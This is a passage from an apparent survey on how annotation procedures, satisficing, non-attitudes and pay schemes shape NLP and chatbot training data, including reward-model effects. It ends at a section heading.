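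The work on instruction bias shifts part of the blame from annotators to task designers. Designers can ask an annotator to drop a personal habit, or hire someone else, but when a habit comes from the examples in the instructions, conscientious annotators may well show it most because they studied them. Someone who writes a false caption with "not" in it has done what the task required, and only the people who hold the whole dataset can discover that thousands of others did the same. Even the personal habits that Geva and colleagues measured matter as much as they do because researchers chose to have a few people write most of the data.

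In *Get Their Hands Dirty, Not Mine*, Zhu and Rzeszotarski (2024) imagine a research team that wants examples of "a good output from a chatbot". If the team gives no further instruction, annotators have to guess which chatbot it means and what counts as good, so the results will be inconsistent however hard they try. If annotators instead use ChatGPT after the team told them not to, the fault is theirs. The team might see similarly poor data in both cases. The two causes can also combine, since an annotator given only the vague instruction might use ChatGPT in good faith, as a sensible place to find good chatbot output.

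Annotators are still partly to blame for these artifacts. The SNLI researchers found a few crowdworkers reusing one sentence for many different captions, though nothing in the example encouraged this.

### Attempts to redesign the task

Four experiments in 2020 and 2021 tested whether a better procedure would remove artifacts. Samuel Bowman, the first author of the SNLI paper, worked on all four.

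Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020), in *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, had 19 professional annotators produce five datasets of 8,500 pairs each. For the baseline, the annotators wrote three hypotheses from scratch for each premise, as in MultiNLI. For the other four, respectively, they read a whole paragraph instead of a sentence, edited a copy of the premise, edited a similar sentence from elsewhere, and wrote hypotheses that fitted one premise but not a second, similar one.

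The researchers measured artifacts by training a model on the hypotheses alone. They measured how useful the data was by training a general language model on each dataset, then on eight other language tasks, and averaging the scores. Without any inference data, the average was 67.3.

| What annotators did | Accuracy from the hypothesis alone | Average on eight other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote from scratch (baseline) | 57.9% | 72.2 |
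| Read a whole paragraph | 48.3% | 70.3 |
| Edited a copy of the premise | 40.4% | 69.6 |
| Edited a similar sentence | 45.1% | 70.3 |
| Wrote to fit one premise and not another | 56.9% (two labels, so guessing gets about half) | 69.2 |

Editing the premise reduced the leak to a few points above guessing. In the baseline data, 231 of the 255 uses of "never" were in contradictions, but this link between negation and contradiction largely disappeared when annotators edited existing text. Yet all four cleaner datasets were less useful than the baseline. The baseline also did better with a second language model, though by smaller margins. Bowman and colleagues suggest that a blank box encourages a kind of creativity that is good for training, and that artifacts are "a tolerable side-effect" of it.

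If writing causes artifacts, researchers could avoid them by having crowdworkers only label existing sentences. Vania, Chen and Bowman (2020), in *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples*, used software to pair similar sentences from news articles and Wikipedia, or to pair an English sentence with a machine translation of its foreign counterpart, and crowdworkers then labeled the pairs. The same budget bought about twice as many pairs this way. But when the researchers used the data to prepare a strong model for other tasks, all three automatically paired datasets lowered its average score, by 3.7 to 5.3 points, while the two datasets written by crowdworkers barely changed it. With a weaker model, the source of the data made little difference.

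The negative words that gave away the label mostly disappeared from the news pairs that software had matched, but word overlap became a stronger clue. The two sentences in these pairs shared 47% of their vocabulary when the label was entailment and 22% when it was contradiction, compared with 24% and 18% in the pairs that crowdworkers had written. The software tended to select near-identical sentences, which usually do entail each other. The design of a procedure can evidently create artifacts even when no one writes sentences for the task.

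Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021), in *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*, randomly assigned crowdworkers to four procedures for writing multiple-choice questions about a passage. One group only wrote questions. Another also explained each question, which did not help, partly because nearly half the explanations in a sample were duplicates or near-duplicates. The other two groups went through several rounds of grading and feedback, one from experts and the other mostly from other crowdworkers, and only the best workers continued.

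Feedback from experts reduced the artifacts. A model that saw the passage and the four possible answers, but not the question, picked the right answer 70% of the time for the plain group and 52% for the expert group. Guessing would get 25%. The expert group's questions were also harder for models that saw the question, passage and answers. They were no better as training data, but Nangia and colleagues caution that about 1,500 questions per group may be too few to tell. The expert group also developed its own pattern of writing generic questions, such as "Which of the following is true?", which made up about 15% of its questions, compared with 3% in the plain group.

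Parrish, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?*, tried to reduce artifacts while crowdworkers were still writing the data. Over five weekly rounds, linguists examined the new hypotheses, banned words that gave each label away and offered small bonuses for less obvious constructions. By the last round, crowdworkers writing a false statement could not use "never", "no", "not" or "nothing". The hypotheses revealed their labels less than those from a group without linguists, and the gap widened with each round, but a model could still guess the label from the hypothesis alone more often than chance.

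The linguists' version was also a harder test, and models scored about 5 points lower on it. Training on this version helped models with some items designed to catch those that treat shared words as proof of entailment, but did not improve their scores on test sets from other sources. A chatroom where crowdworkers could question the linguists had no measurable effect on the data. Counting the linguists' time, each example cost 31% more than in the ordinary procedure, or 58% more with the chatroom.

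These experiments make a good case for redesigning the task when the data will be used for testing, but not when it will be used for training. They used small datasets and language models from around 2019, so they cannot rule out a benefit at the scale of a modern company. They also measured usefulness by accuracy on other tests, and did not measure whether the cleaner sentences were more like what people write for their own reasons.

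### Demonstrations without a label

Demonstrations have no labels, so a model can't use artifacts to guess them, the shortcut that made SNLI look easier than it was. But a chatbot trained on demonstrations learns to imitate their wording, including any artifacts. Bowman and colleagues' tolerance for artifacts is therefore less reassuring for demonstrations, because they judged data by what models could do after training on it and didn't train the models to write like the annotators.

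Preference data has labels because annotators mark which response is better, so a company could adapt the hypothesis-only test by hiding the prompt and training a classifier to predict the preferred response. Some success wouldn't indicate a problem, because a garbled response is worse whatever the prompt was. Very high accuracy would suggest that annotators chose responses based on features that have little to do with the prompt.

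Copying from examples probably carries over most directly. Suppose a company's guidelines include a model answer that opens with a line of sympathy, gives three numbered steps and closes with an offer of more help. An annotator asked how to tell a landlord about moving out early might well follow the same structure. A reviewer checking that response alone would have no reason to reject it, because the fault would appear only across thousands of responses, when advice on leases, sprained ankles and tax forms all had that structure.

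Annotators' personal habits may also carry over. InstructGPT used about 40 contractors, fewer than the 84 annotators behind OpenBookQA, the dataset on which models generalized worst to new annotators.

*Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (Shaib, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence against blaming demonstrations for chatbots' repetitive style. A syntactic template is a recurring sequence of parts of speech. For instance, "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" follow one template, though they share few words. When OLMo, a model whose training data is public, summarised film reviews, about 97% of its summaries contained at least one common template of six words. The researchers found that 76% of the templates in model-written text also appeared in the pretraining data, compared with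 35% of those in text by people. The model had learned these templates by the first saved checkpoint, long before anyone fine-tuned it, and later training did not overwrite them.

Some of what readers recognise as chatbot style may therefore owe little to paid annotators. But even when a pattern appears in web text, where the model could have learned it, fine-tuning might still make the model use it more often. Sequences of parts of speech also leave out much of what guidelines affect, such as how readily a reply hedges or whether it asks the user anything.

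*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) suggests that the wording of prompts matters too. The researchers trained versions of a later OLMo model on artificial data in which each subject area had its own sentence patterns. When they put questions from one area into another area's patterns, accuracy mostly fell by 40 to 60 percentage points. Using larger models or instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning, did not fix this. The researchers built the link between subject and sentence pattern into the data, so the result shows that models can learn such a link, not how often it occurs in prompts written by paid annotators. But annotators could easily create one if each subject has its own instructions and they copy the examples in them.

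Guidelines sometimes become training data themselves. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Natural Instructions, a dataset for training models to follow instructions, takes its material from guidelines that researchers wrote for crowdworkers. An example written to guide crowdworkers can therefore end up training a model. Developers increasingly use models to generate instruction data instead, but this does not guarantee more variety. *Under the Surface* (2024) compares four such datasets with human-written ones and finds that the human-written ones cover a wider range of tasks.

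No published study seems to have repeated the experiment with the ten students on demonstrations for a chatbot. A company could do so cheaply by giving half its annotators guidelines with example answers and the other half the same guidelines without them, then comparing how the responses open, how long they run and how often they ask the user something. Removing the example answers permanently might be a mistake, since annotators would again have to guess what the company means by a good response. Parmar and colleagues recommend keeping a large, varied pool of examples and showing each annotator a different random selection, so that people still learn what the company wants without all copying the same answer.

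## Satisficing and answers given without an opinion

Careful annotators can leave artifacts in data by studying the examples in their instructions. Annotators who are tired, bored or lack the knowledge for a task leave different artifacts, because they look for an answer that is good enough. This is called satisficing, a word the economist Herbert Simon coined in the 1950s from "satisfy" and "suffice". Simon argued that people seldom have the time or information to compare every option, so they set a standard and take the first option that meets it. Someone selling a house, for example, may accept the first offer above a certain price.

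Satisficing, or stopping at a good-enough answer, is fine in ordinary life and may be a sensible use of an annotator's time. It becomes a problem when a developer treats the answer as the annotator's considered judgement.

### Four steps, and how people skip them

In 1991 the psychologist Jon Krosnick used Simon's idea to explain poor answers in surveys. *Position* (Eckman, Plank and Kreuter, 2024) summarises the theory for AI researchers, starting with the four steps a careful respondent takes. The respondent works out what the question means, searches memory for relevant information, combines it into a judgement, and fits that judgement to one of the answers on offer. An annotator comparing two replies to the tenant who wants to move out early has to decide what "more helpful" means here, recall what they know about leases, weigh a kind but vague reply against a curt but exact one, and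 turn that judgement into, say, a 5 on a 7-point scale.

In weak satisficing, people do all four steps carelessly and may settle for the first acceptable option. In strong satisficing, they skip searching their memory and weighing what they recall, and pick an answer that looks defensible.

A weak satisficer comparing two replies might skim both, notice that one has numbered steps, and choose it. A strong satisficer might give every reply 4 out of 5, or always choose the one on the left. Survey researchers call this straightlining.

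Krosnick's distinction between weak and strong satisficing was made for survey questions, but it also applies to writing tasks. Given a question about a lease, a weak satisficer writes the first advice that comes to mind without checking how much notice a tenant owes. A strong satisficer writes "check your lease and talk to your landlord", then submits nearly the same paragraph for the next question about a contract. Some of the SNLI crowdworkers did this when they reused one sentence for many captions. The most extreme shortcut is to have a chatbot write the response. Repeated text is easier to detect than a careless rating, because a single rating of 4 looks the same whether or not the annotator read the reply.

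Krosnick claimed that satisficing grows with the difficulty of the task and falls with the person's ability and motivation. If so, an annotator would take more shortcuts on tax law than on sprained ankles, and more on the fortieth item than on the fourth. Eckman and colleagues report a similar pattern in surveys, where shortcuts become more common as the survey gets longer. Respondents also tend not to read instructions or click on definitions, especially when they think they already know the term. The rating form for InstructGPT put extra information about three of its questions behind links or pop-ups, so some annotators may never have seen it.

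Some respondents also learn that answering "yes" brings up follow-up questions, so they start saying "no" to avoid the extra work. Beck (2025), in *Improving Annotation Quality*, found that when annotators checked labels they believed an AI system had suggested, they were less likely to correct a label if reporting an error meant supplying the right value. A reviewer who has to rewrite every response they reject has the same reason to accept a mediocre one.

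### The same tweets on different screens

Annotators judge one item after another in the same way and often decide for themselves when to stop, while survey respondents answer many different questions, mostly about themselves, and stop when they reach the end. But annotators who say which reply is more helpful are giving an opinion, and survey layout and wording affect opinions more than other kinds of answers.

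In *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), Kern, Eckman and colleagues tested whether layout affects annotators too. They recruited 917 Americans through Prolific, an online research platform, at a fixed hourly wage, and gave each up to 50 tweets to check for hate speech and offensive language. Everyone read the same definitions and examples. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five layouts, and three annotators judged each of the 3,000 tweets in each layout.

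| Layout | Marked offensive | Marked as hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| One screen, tick all that apply | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

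The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Satisficing would explain this, because someone who has ticked one box can feel finished. Separate yes-or-no questions make people consider each label, but they also lead some people to say yes regardless, so the higher figures aren't necessarily more accurate. In the two layouts with separate rounds, annotators used each label more often when its round came first. Kern and colleagues suggest fatigue may have lowered the quality of the second round.

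The researchers also took the most common label for each tweet in each layout and compared these labels between layouts, using a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement ranged from 0.63 to 0.74 for offensive language and from 0.48 to 0.60 for hate speech. These figures exaggerate the effect of layout, because two groups of three people would also disagree about many tweets if they used the same screen, and the study didn't compare groups that did.

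The differences carried over to models when Kern and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model, separately on the labels from each layout. For offensive language, the model trained on the single-screen labels scored 77.2% on a measure that gives equal weight to offensive and inoffensive tweets, while the other four models scored between 79.2% and 80.2%. It scored lowest on test labels from every layout, including its own, which suggests that the single screen produced poorer data and not just a different standard. The other four models' predictions agreed with one another at 0.86 to 0.90, but with the single-screen model's at only 0.68 to 0.75. For hate speech, no layout stood out so clearly, and scores ranged from 68.1% to 70.4%.

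The effect of question order is harder to predict. In an earlier experiment that Kern and colleagues describe, annotators found hate speech in 46.6% of tweets when asked about it first and 39.3% when asked second. In the larger experiment, the same change in order moved the figure by only 1.4 points.

Earlier items affect answers, as earlier questions do. Beck reports that annotators became slightly less likely to call a tweet hateful or offensive as they worked through the task. They may have been tiring, or later tweets may have seemed mild after worse ones. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) quotes an annotator who said that after several highly subjective texts in a row, they gave the next ones lower subjectivity scores than they might have otherwise. It offers this contrast as one possible reason for differences between annotators, each of whom saw the texts in a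 different random order.

Shuffling the items keeps a single order from biasing all annotators in the same way, though order effects remain. Eckman and colleagues point out that a developer can't shuffle freely when an algorithm chooses each item based on what would most improve the model.

### No opinion, or one made on the spot

Satisficers may have an opinion but not bother to consult it, while other people try hard to answer and find that they have none. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that, on several political issues, people's answers barely predicted their answers to the same question later. He concluded that many of them had no opinion and had answered anyway. Such answers are called non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and even well-informed people can give them on a question they have never considered.

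The psychologist Paul Slovic described a less extreme case in 1995. People often build a preference when asked for one, from whatever considerations come to mind, instead of recalling one they already hold. A constructed preference is real at the time, but it may change with the wording or the setting. The classic evidence is preference reversal, in which people choose A over B but give B the higher number when asked to value each.

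Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, in effect tested whether people's preferences between chatbot replies reverse when the task format changes. Thirty-three people on a graduate computer science course judged pairs of replies from a dataset released by Anthropic. On one occasion they rated each reply from 1 to 5, and on another they saw the same replies side by side and chose the better one or neither. The two verdicts matched exactly in 60% of cases. In another 28%, one method produced a tie and the other a winner, partly because a five-point scale is coarse. In the remaining 12% or so, the same person favoured one reply when rating and the other when choosing. Nobody repeated a task in the same format, so some of these reversals may be ordinary changes of mind.

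Satisficing and non-attitudes need different remedies. Longer deadlines or better pay might help an annotator who is skimming, and the section on payment and review discusses whether they do. But neither gives an annotator a view on which of two polite greetings is better. When annotators have no opinion, a company can let them say so or leave the question out.

Annotators seldom choose "don't know", however. Eckman and colleagues cite an experiment that offered the option to half the annotators labeling a set of tweets. Fewer than 3% chose it, and the overall distribution of labels did not change. Perhaps nearly everyone had a view about whether a tweet was offensive. Paid annotators might also suspect that "don't know" counts as unfinished work. Dsouza and Kovatchev's annotators chose "neither" 20% of the time when comparing two replies, but that answer can express the opinion that the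 replies are equally good.

### How a shortcut becomes a reward

The effect of these answers on a model depends on how people without an opinion choose. If 100 annotators compare a long reply with a short one, for example, 20 might have no opinion and pick the longer reply because it looks more thorough. If the other 80 have an opinion and split evenly, the longer reply wins 60 of the 100 comparisons.

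A reward model turns these choices into scores with the formula described earlier, known as the Bradley-Terry model. Solved for the gap between the two scores, the formula gives

r(longer) − r(shorter) = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

Among people with an opinion, the gap should be zero. The reward model has learned a preference for length that those people, as a group, did not express, and training a chatbot against it would tend to make replies longer. Collecting a million comparisons instead of a hundred would only make the estimate of 0.41 more precise.

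If the 20 had flipped coins, they would have split about 10 to 10 and left the gap at zero. When there is a real preference to measure, random answers can make it look weaker, but they don't reverse it. If three-quarters of the people with a view prefer reply A, the correct gap is ln(3), or about 1.10, but adding the 20 coin-flippers cuts A's share to 70% and the gap to 0.85.

If annotators without an opinion all take the same shortcut, such as choosing the longer reply, they can reverse the majority preference of those who have one. Suppose that 80 of 100 annotators have a view, and 60% of those 80 prefer the shorter reply. The longer reply gets 32 of their votes, plus all 20 from the annotators without a view, and wins 52 to 48. The shorter reply would win only if more than 62.5% of the annotators with a view preferred it.

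These percentages are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real share of annotators who choose this way. Some evidence suggests that people give longer replies higher ratings. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people talk to 21 chatbots and rate the replies. They told the chatbots to stay within about 50 words, partly to keep length from distorting the ratings. Longer replies still scored higher, as did replies that ended with a question. But the style and content features they tested explained only 6% of the variation in scores, and a longer reply may be better because it says more.

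### Four kinds of answer

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort annotators' responses into four categories to distinguish preferences from other answers. They argue that developers have spent years improving how they combine people's preferences without checking whether the answers are preferences.

| Category | What lies behind the answer | Typical sign | Proposed treatment |
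|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No opinion | Widely different scores for the same content, with little in it to have an opinion about | Leave it out or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A view put together on the spot | Scores that change with wording or context | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | Confusion, inattention or misuse of the scale | A high score for an obvious failure | Fix the form or screen the annotators |
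| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though perhaps not a settled one | Similar scores at different times and under different wordings | Train on it and keep differences between people |

A measurement artifact here is a single faulty answer, whereas an annotation artifact is a pattern across a dataset. The table has no separate row for satisficing, and an annotator who skims could produce any of the first three signs.

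Ghafouri and colleagues looked for these signs in two public datasets. In PRISM, collected by Kirk and colleagues, people rated replies by moving a slider that ran from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100, which the raters didn't see. In *PluriHarms*, by Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 to 100.

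Software first found pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. A pair counted as inconsistent if the two scores were at least 15 points apart. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms, 240 of 673 (36%) were.

Many of the pairs in the PRISM count may not be inconsistent. In 70 of the 136 pairs, the chatbots gave different replies to the same prompt, and different replies can deserve different scores. For their closer analysis, Ghafouri and colleagues dropped these pairs and any whose replies came from different chatbots. That left 44 cases in which one person gave different scores to the same reply from the same chatbot.

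The researchers sorted the 44 cases by hand and classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. In the most striking case, someone typed "Hello", the chatbot offered to help, and the person scored that reply 10, 50 and 100 on what the researchers describe as three occasions. Another person gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers called this a constructed preference because the answer could seem balanced or evasive.

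Some of these repeated ratings may have been made on a single screen. After the first turn of a PRISM conversation, people rated two replies sampled from the same chatbot side by side, and when the message was only "thank you", the two could easily be identical. Kirk and colleagues also found a spike in scores at exactly 50, which the software recorded when someone didn't move the slider. Four of the nine PRISM cases that Ghafouri and colleagues print as examples, including the "Hello" case, have a score of 50. A person who rates one of two identical replies and ignores the other has taken a shortcut, which is weak evidence about whether they have an opinion on the subject.

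The sorting also depended on the researchers' own view of what people could plausibly care about. They classed all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, as non-attitudes, but they had used generic content as one reason to class a case that way. They also examined only inconsistent pairs, so the 57% share of non-attitudes describes 44 such pairs and not preference data in general.

In PluriHarms, nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared ratings for three pairs of prompts that they judged to mean the same thing. Of the paired ratings, 16.7% differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

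The wordings may not have been equivalent. The average ratings for the two reactor prompts were 79.6 and 64.7, so the raters as a group saw a difference that the researchers did not. One prompt mentioned ignoring alarms and the other mentioned maximising power output, and a reader might reasonably find the first more reckless. For two questions about where Goldman Sachs executives studied, only 5% of the paired ratings were that far apart. The researchers note that one person decided which prompts were equivalent, and that a few pairs are weak evidence for general claims.

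### What the filter removes

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifts average ratings by about 13 points on a 100-point scale.

Their appendix supports smaller numbers. They divided annotators into a more consistent half and a less consistent half, repeatedly drew five people for each prompt, and called the prompt harmful if most of the five rated it above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, using only the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11%. Using only the less consistent half changed it on 11 prompts. The 18.6% figure appears to add these together, since 28 out of 150 is 18.7%, but a developer who filters out the less consistent annotators would see only the first change. Similarly, the more consistent half's average rating was 13.19 points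 higher than the other half's, so removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by half that gap, about 6.6 points.

Even 11% is a lot if those verdicts decide what a chatbot refuses to discuss. But the figure would probably be lower for everyday requests, because Li and colleagues deliberately filled PluriHarms with borderline prompts, on which a few votes can change the outcome.

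A harder problem is whether the people in the less consistent half were inconsistent. For this analysis, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated a ratio for each person and theme:

inconsistency = variance of the person's ratings within the theme ÷ variance expected in a random set of that person's ratings

Variance measures how spread out the ratings are. A ratio well below 1 means that someone's ratings vary much less across prompts on one theme than across prompts picked at random. Ghafouri and colleagues treat this as a sign of a stable preference, and a ratio near 1 as a sign of a weak or missing one.

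But Li and colleagues chose the prompts within each theme to range from harmless to dangerous. Suppose two people rate four prompts about privacy, from a question about how schools record grades to a request for a particular child's personal details. One gives all four about 80 because privacy worries her. The other gives 10, 40, 70 and 95. If their ratings are equally spread out overall, the second person has the higher ratio and is more likely to be filtered out, although he may have read the prompts more closely. This kind of filter can therefore favour people who react to the topic over people who judge the specific request.

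That could also help explain why the consistent half gave higher harm ratings, if many of them were marking whole topics as dangerous. Random answering in the less consistent half would explain the result just as well. People who answer at random have ratios near 1 and averages near the middle of the scale, so they would lower that half's ratings if most attentive people rated above the middle.

Research on who gives which ratings is inconclusive. Li and colleagues found that more educated, male or liberal annotators tended to give lower harm ratings, while people with more experience of online abuse gave higher ones. They describe the disagreement as systematic and not simply noise, though these traits explained only about 2% of the variation. Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, education, politics and the other traits they tested barely predicted anyone's ratio. Filtering therefore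 probably wouldn't remove one demographic group, but it would still remove a disproportionate number of lenient raters, and people of any background can hold lenient views.

More reflection does not necessarily make annotators agree. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) compares 60 annotators who went through an extra step, meant to draw on their lived experience, with 44 who did not. The first group gave higher harm ratings, 3.12 on average against 2.78, and its ratings of each item varied more, though part of that difference may come from having more raters per item. A developer who takes disagreement as a sign of carelessness would wrongly have trusted the group that did not go through the extra step.

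To tell noise from an unusual opinion, researchers need to ask the same person the same question again some time later. Someone who really holds an unusual view should give the same answer both times, unlike someone who is guessing. PluriHarms contains no repeated prompts, so researchers can't tell from its ratings whether a filter removes people who are guessing or people with unusual views. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether filtering or weighting on this basis produces better reward models.

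### Quick answers, changed minds and concrete choices

Annotators can answer some questions quickly without taking a shortcut. For example, if one of two replies tells a tenant to stop paying rent and disappear, an honest annotator can choose the other in five seconds. Beck notes that researchers have hardly studied speeding or straightlining in annotation, so a company that discards fast answers has little evidence for where to set the cutoff.

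Inconsistent answers can be honest too. A person who values one reply's kindness and another's precision may favour each on different days, and the Bradley-Terry formula allows for this because it gives each choice a probability. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that if someone chooses A in 75% of settings, training on that weak preference can be defensible. They are concerned about answers that change with something a model should not learn, such as the order of the replies on the screen, and about answers that have no preference behind them. A developer who sees each comparison only once can't tell these cases apart.

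The most serious objection to applying Converse's findings here is that his respondents faced abstract questions about policy, while an annotator has two concrete texts to read. Someone with no view on housing policy can still see that one reply answers the tenant's question and the other doesn't. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for replies that clearly differ in quality. But many of the choices that matter for alignment are less clear, because they depend on standards as abstract as the questions in a political survey. For example, an annotator may have to judge whether a reply about abortion is neutral, or whether a warm reply is patronising.

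Dsouza and Kovatchev found no evidence that choosing between two replies is easier than scoring one and so gives better data, as developers have assumed. Two annotators agreed about as well when they rated replies (0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) as when they compared them (0.43). Mostly different items caused serious disagreement in the two formats, so much of the difficulty came from the format rather than the replies. The study had only two annotators per item and deliberately left "quality" undefined, so a company with detailed guidelines might get different results.

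Repeating some items would test many of these doubts. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing each annotator 5% to 8% of their items a second time, with at least 20 other items in between. They estimate that repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 project. Repeats would expose annotators who guess, but not those who consistently interpret a question differently from their colleagues. If one annotator always reads "helpful" as "comforting" and another always reads it as "accurate", each would give consistent answers and pass the test, and the reward model would average their answers to two different questions.

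## What payment and review do to the data

Some annotators skim even though they have opinions worth recording. A company can try to make them more careful by changing how it pays them or checks their work.

Annotators face several incentives at once. The company sets the level of pay and pays either by the hour or at a piece rate, a fixed sum for each finished item. It may offer a bonus for good work, mix in golden questions (items whose answers it already knows), and refuse to pay for responses that a reviewer rejects. It also decides who gets more work. Whether better pay improves the data depends on what an annotator has to do to earn it.

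### A dollar an item

Suppose a company pays $1 for each accepted response. A careful annotator who spends 10 minutes on each response and has 2% rejected earns $5.88 an hour. A hurried annotator who spends 4 minutes on each and has 20% rejected earns $12 an hour. Reviewers would have to reject about 61% of the hurried annotator's work before the two earned the same.

These figures are invented, but they show how a piece rate can change a dataset without changing anyone's habits. If the two annotators work the same hours, about two-thirds of the accepted responses come from the hurried one, and an annotator who had a chatbot write the responses would be faster still.

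Hourly pay removes this advantage, although a target time for each item brings some of it back. The prospect of future work favours the careful annotator. If the company drops the hurried annotator after a 40-hour week, that person leaves with $480, and the careful annotator's total earnings pass that amount early in the third week. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, a worker whose work is rejected loses the fee and gets a lower approval rating, which serves as their reputation.

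Workers can respond sensibly to the threat of rejection only if they know what leads to it. *Confusing the Crowd* (Wu and Quinn, 2017) examined 135 Mechanical Turk tasks, each from a different buyer. Up to 81% of the buyers clearly explained what workers should enter, but 77% did not explain how they would decide whether to accept the work.

Pay schemes can also contain sudden jumps. Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026), in *INCLUDE-2.0*, describe how they paid people to collect exam questions in 91 languages for testing models. The payment for up to 2,000 questions was

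P = N × (r + b) × m

where N is the number of questions, r is the rate for each, b is 5 cents if the source needed manual parsing, and m is 1.05 for questions from one or two subject areas or 1.10 for more. The rate r is 50 cents for 300 to 500 questions and 60 cents for 501 to 800, and the higher rate applies to the whole batch. Without the parsing bonus, and with m at 1.05, a contributor earns $262.50 for 500 questions and $315.63 for 501, so the last question is worth about $53.

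Someone with 480 good questions would earn about $3 for each of the next 21, compared with the usual 53 cents, and might be less selective about them. Beyond 2,000 questions, the scheme pays only $50 for each extra thousand. The questions came from existing exams and native speakers checked them, so the pay scheme had little influence on their wording, but it could still affect how many questions a contributor submitted and from which subjects.

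### What extra money buys

Mason and Watts published two experiments on pay at Mechanical Turk in 2009. In one, people put traffic-camera images in order, and in the other they solved word searches. Those who were paid more did more work, but not better work. They also thought the work was worth more, so they were no more motivated than people who were paid less. However, paying for each completed puzzle produced better work for less money than paying for each word found. Someone paid per criterion to write rubrics may be similarly tempted to stop after the easy ones or to pad the list.

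Performance bonuses also looked unpromising at first. *Designing incentives for inexpert raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) compared 14 financial and social schemes on a content analysis task and found that most made little difference to quality, though the bonuses were only 3 cents on top of a 30-cent fee. *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* (Yin, Chen and Sun, 2013) offered between 4 and 32 cents on top of a 1-cent fee and found that the size of the bonus alone affected neither quality nor effort. However, when people did two similar tasks in a row, their effort and quality on the second rose if the bonus had gone up and fell if it had gone down.

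Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, explain much of this disagreement. They paid 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers 50 cents each to proofread an article containing 20 planted spelling mistakes. Some workers could earn another $1 by finding at least 75% of the mistakes that other workers found. These workers found 1.3 more mistakes on average than workers with no bonus. A 5-cent bonus did not help in a later experiment, which fits the disappointing result from Shaw and colleagues. Yin, Chen and Sun offered every group a bonus, so they could not tell whether even the smallest one had helped.

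Workers who received the extra dollar no matter how many mistakes they found also found 1.3 more than workers without a bonus. Ho and colleagues suggest that even this bonus led to more effort because workers still thought their pay depended on their work, which a buyer could reject. When the researchers guaranteed the basic fee to anyone who found at least one mistake, workers without a bonus found 1.5 fewer mistakes than those without the guarantee.

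Their model of the worker's choice puts this in a formula:

expected gain = p × P(accepted | q) + b × P(bonus | q) − c(q)

Here q is the quality of the work, p is the basic pay, b is the bonus and c(q) is the effort the worker needs to reach that quality. Both probabilities are the worker's own guesses. When basic pay is higher, a worker loses more pay if the work is rejected, so a worker who fears rejection has reason to take more care. A guarantee removes that reason by raising the chance of acceptance to nearly 1 even for poor work.

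Vague standards can therefore produce more effort than clear but low ones. Workers who had to find five mistakes to earn the bonus found 1.9 fewer than workers who had to find 25% of the mistakes others found, although the two targets were nearly the same. Extra effort in proofreading goes into finding mistakes, but an annotator writing to an unknown standard might put it into whatever seems likely to satisfy a reviewer, such as more caveats or another paragraph.

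Ho and colleagues then tried other tasks and found that bonuses helped only where people who spent longer also did better.

| Task | Workers | Did better work go with more time? | Did the bonus help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding spelling mistakes | 1,000 | Yes, 0.42 more mistakes found per extra minute | Yes |
| Spotting differences between images | 800 | Yes, 0.17 more correct answers per extra minute | Yes |
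| Copying out handwriting | 220 | No | No clear effect (accuracy was already 95% without it) |
| Transcribing accented speech | 400 | No | No (accuracy was 75% without it) |

The researchers call tasks like the first two effort-responsive. The link between time and quality is just a correlation, and there were only four tasks, but the idea makes sense for demonstrations. A bonus might persuade an annotator to look up how much notice a tenant has to give, but it can't help an annotator who has nowhere to look it up or doesn't understand the lease.

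*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested a bonus in a randomised experiment with 2,784 people. Each was paid £1.95 to check ten greenhouse-gas figures that AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Half could win another £0.75 by being among the most accurate 10%. The offer did not improve accuracy. People caught 82% of misspelt or invented figures but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules. Knowledge was therefore probably a bigger obstacle than effort, though the bonus was also small and hard to win.

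The same experiment shows why a company should be careful about what it counts as good checking. Requiring people to supply the right value discouraged them from reporting errors, but it also led them to wrongly change fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was no lower.

### Paying for care that nobody can see

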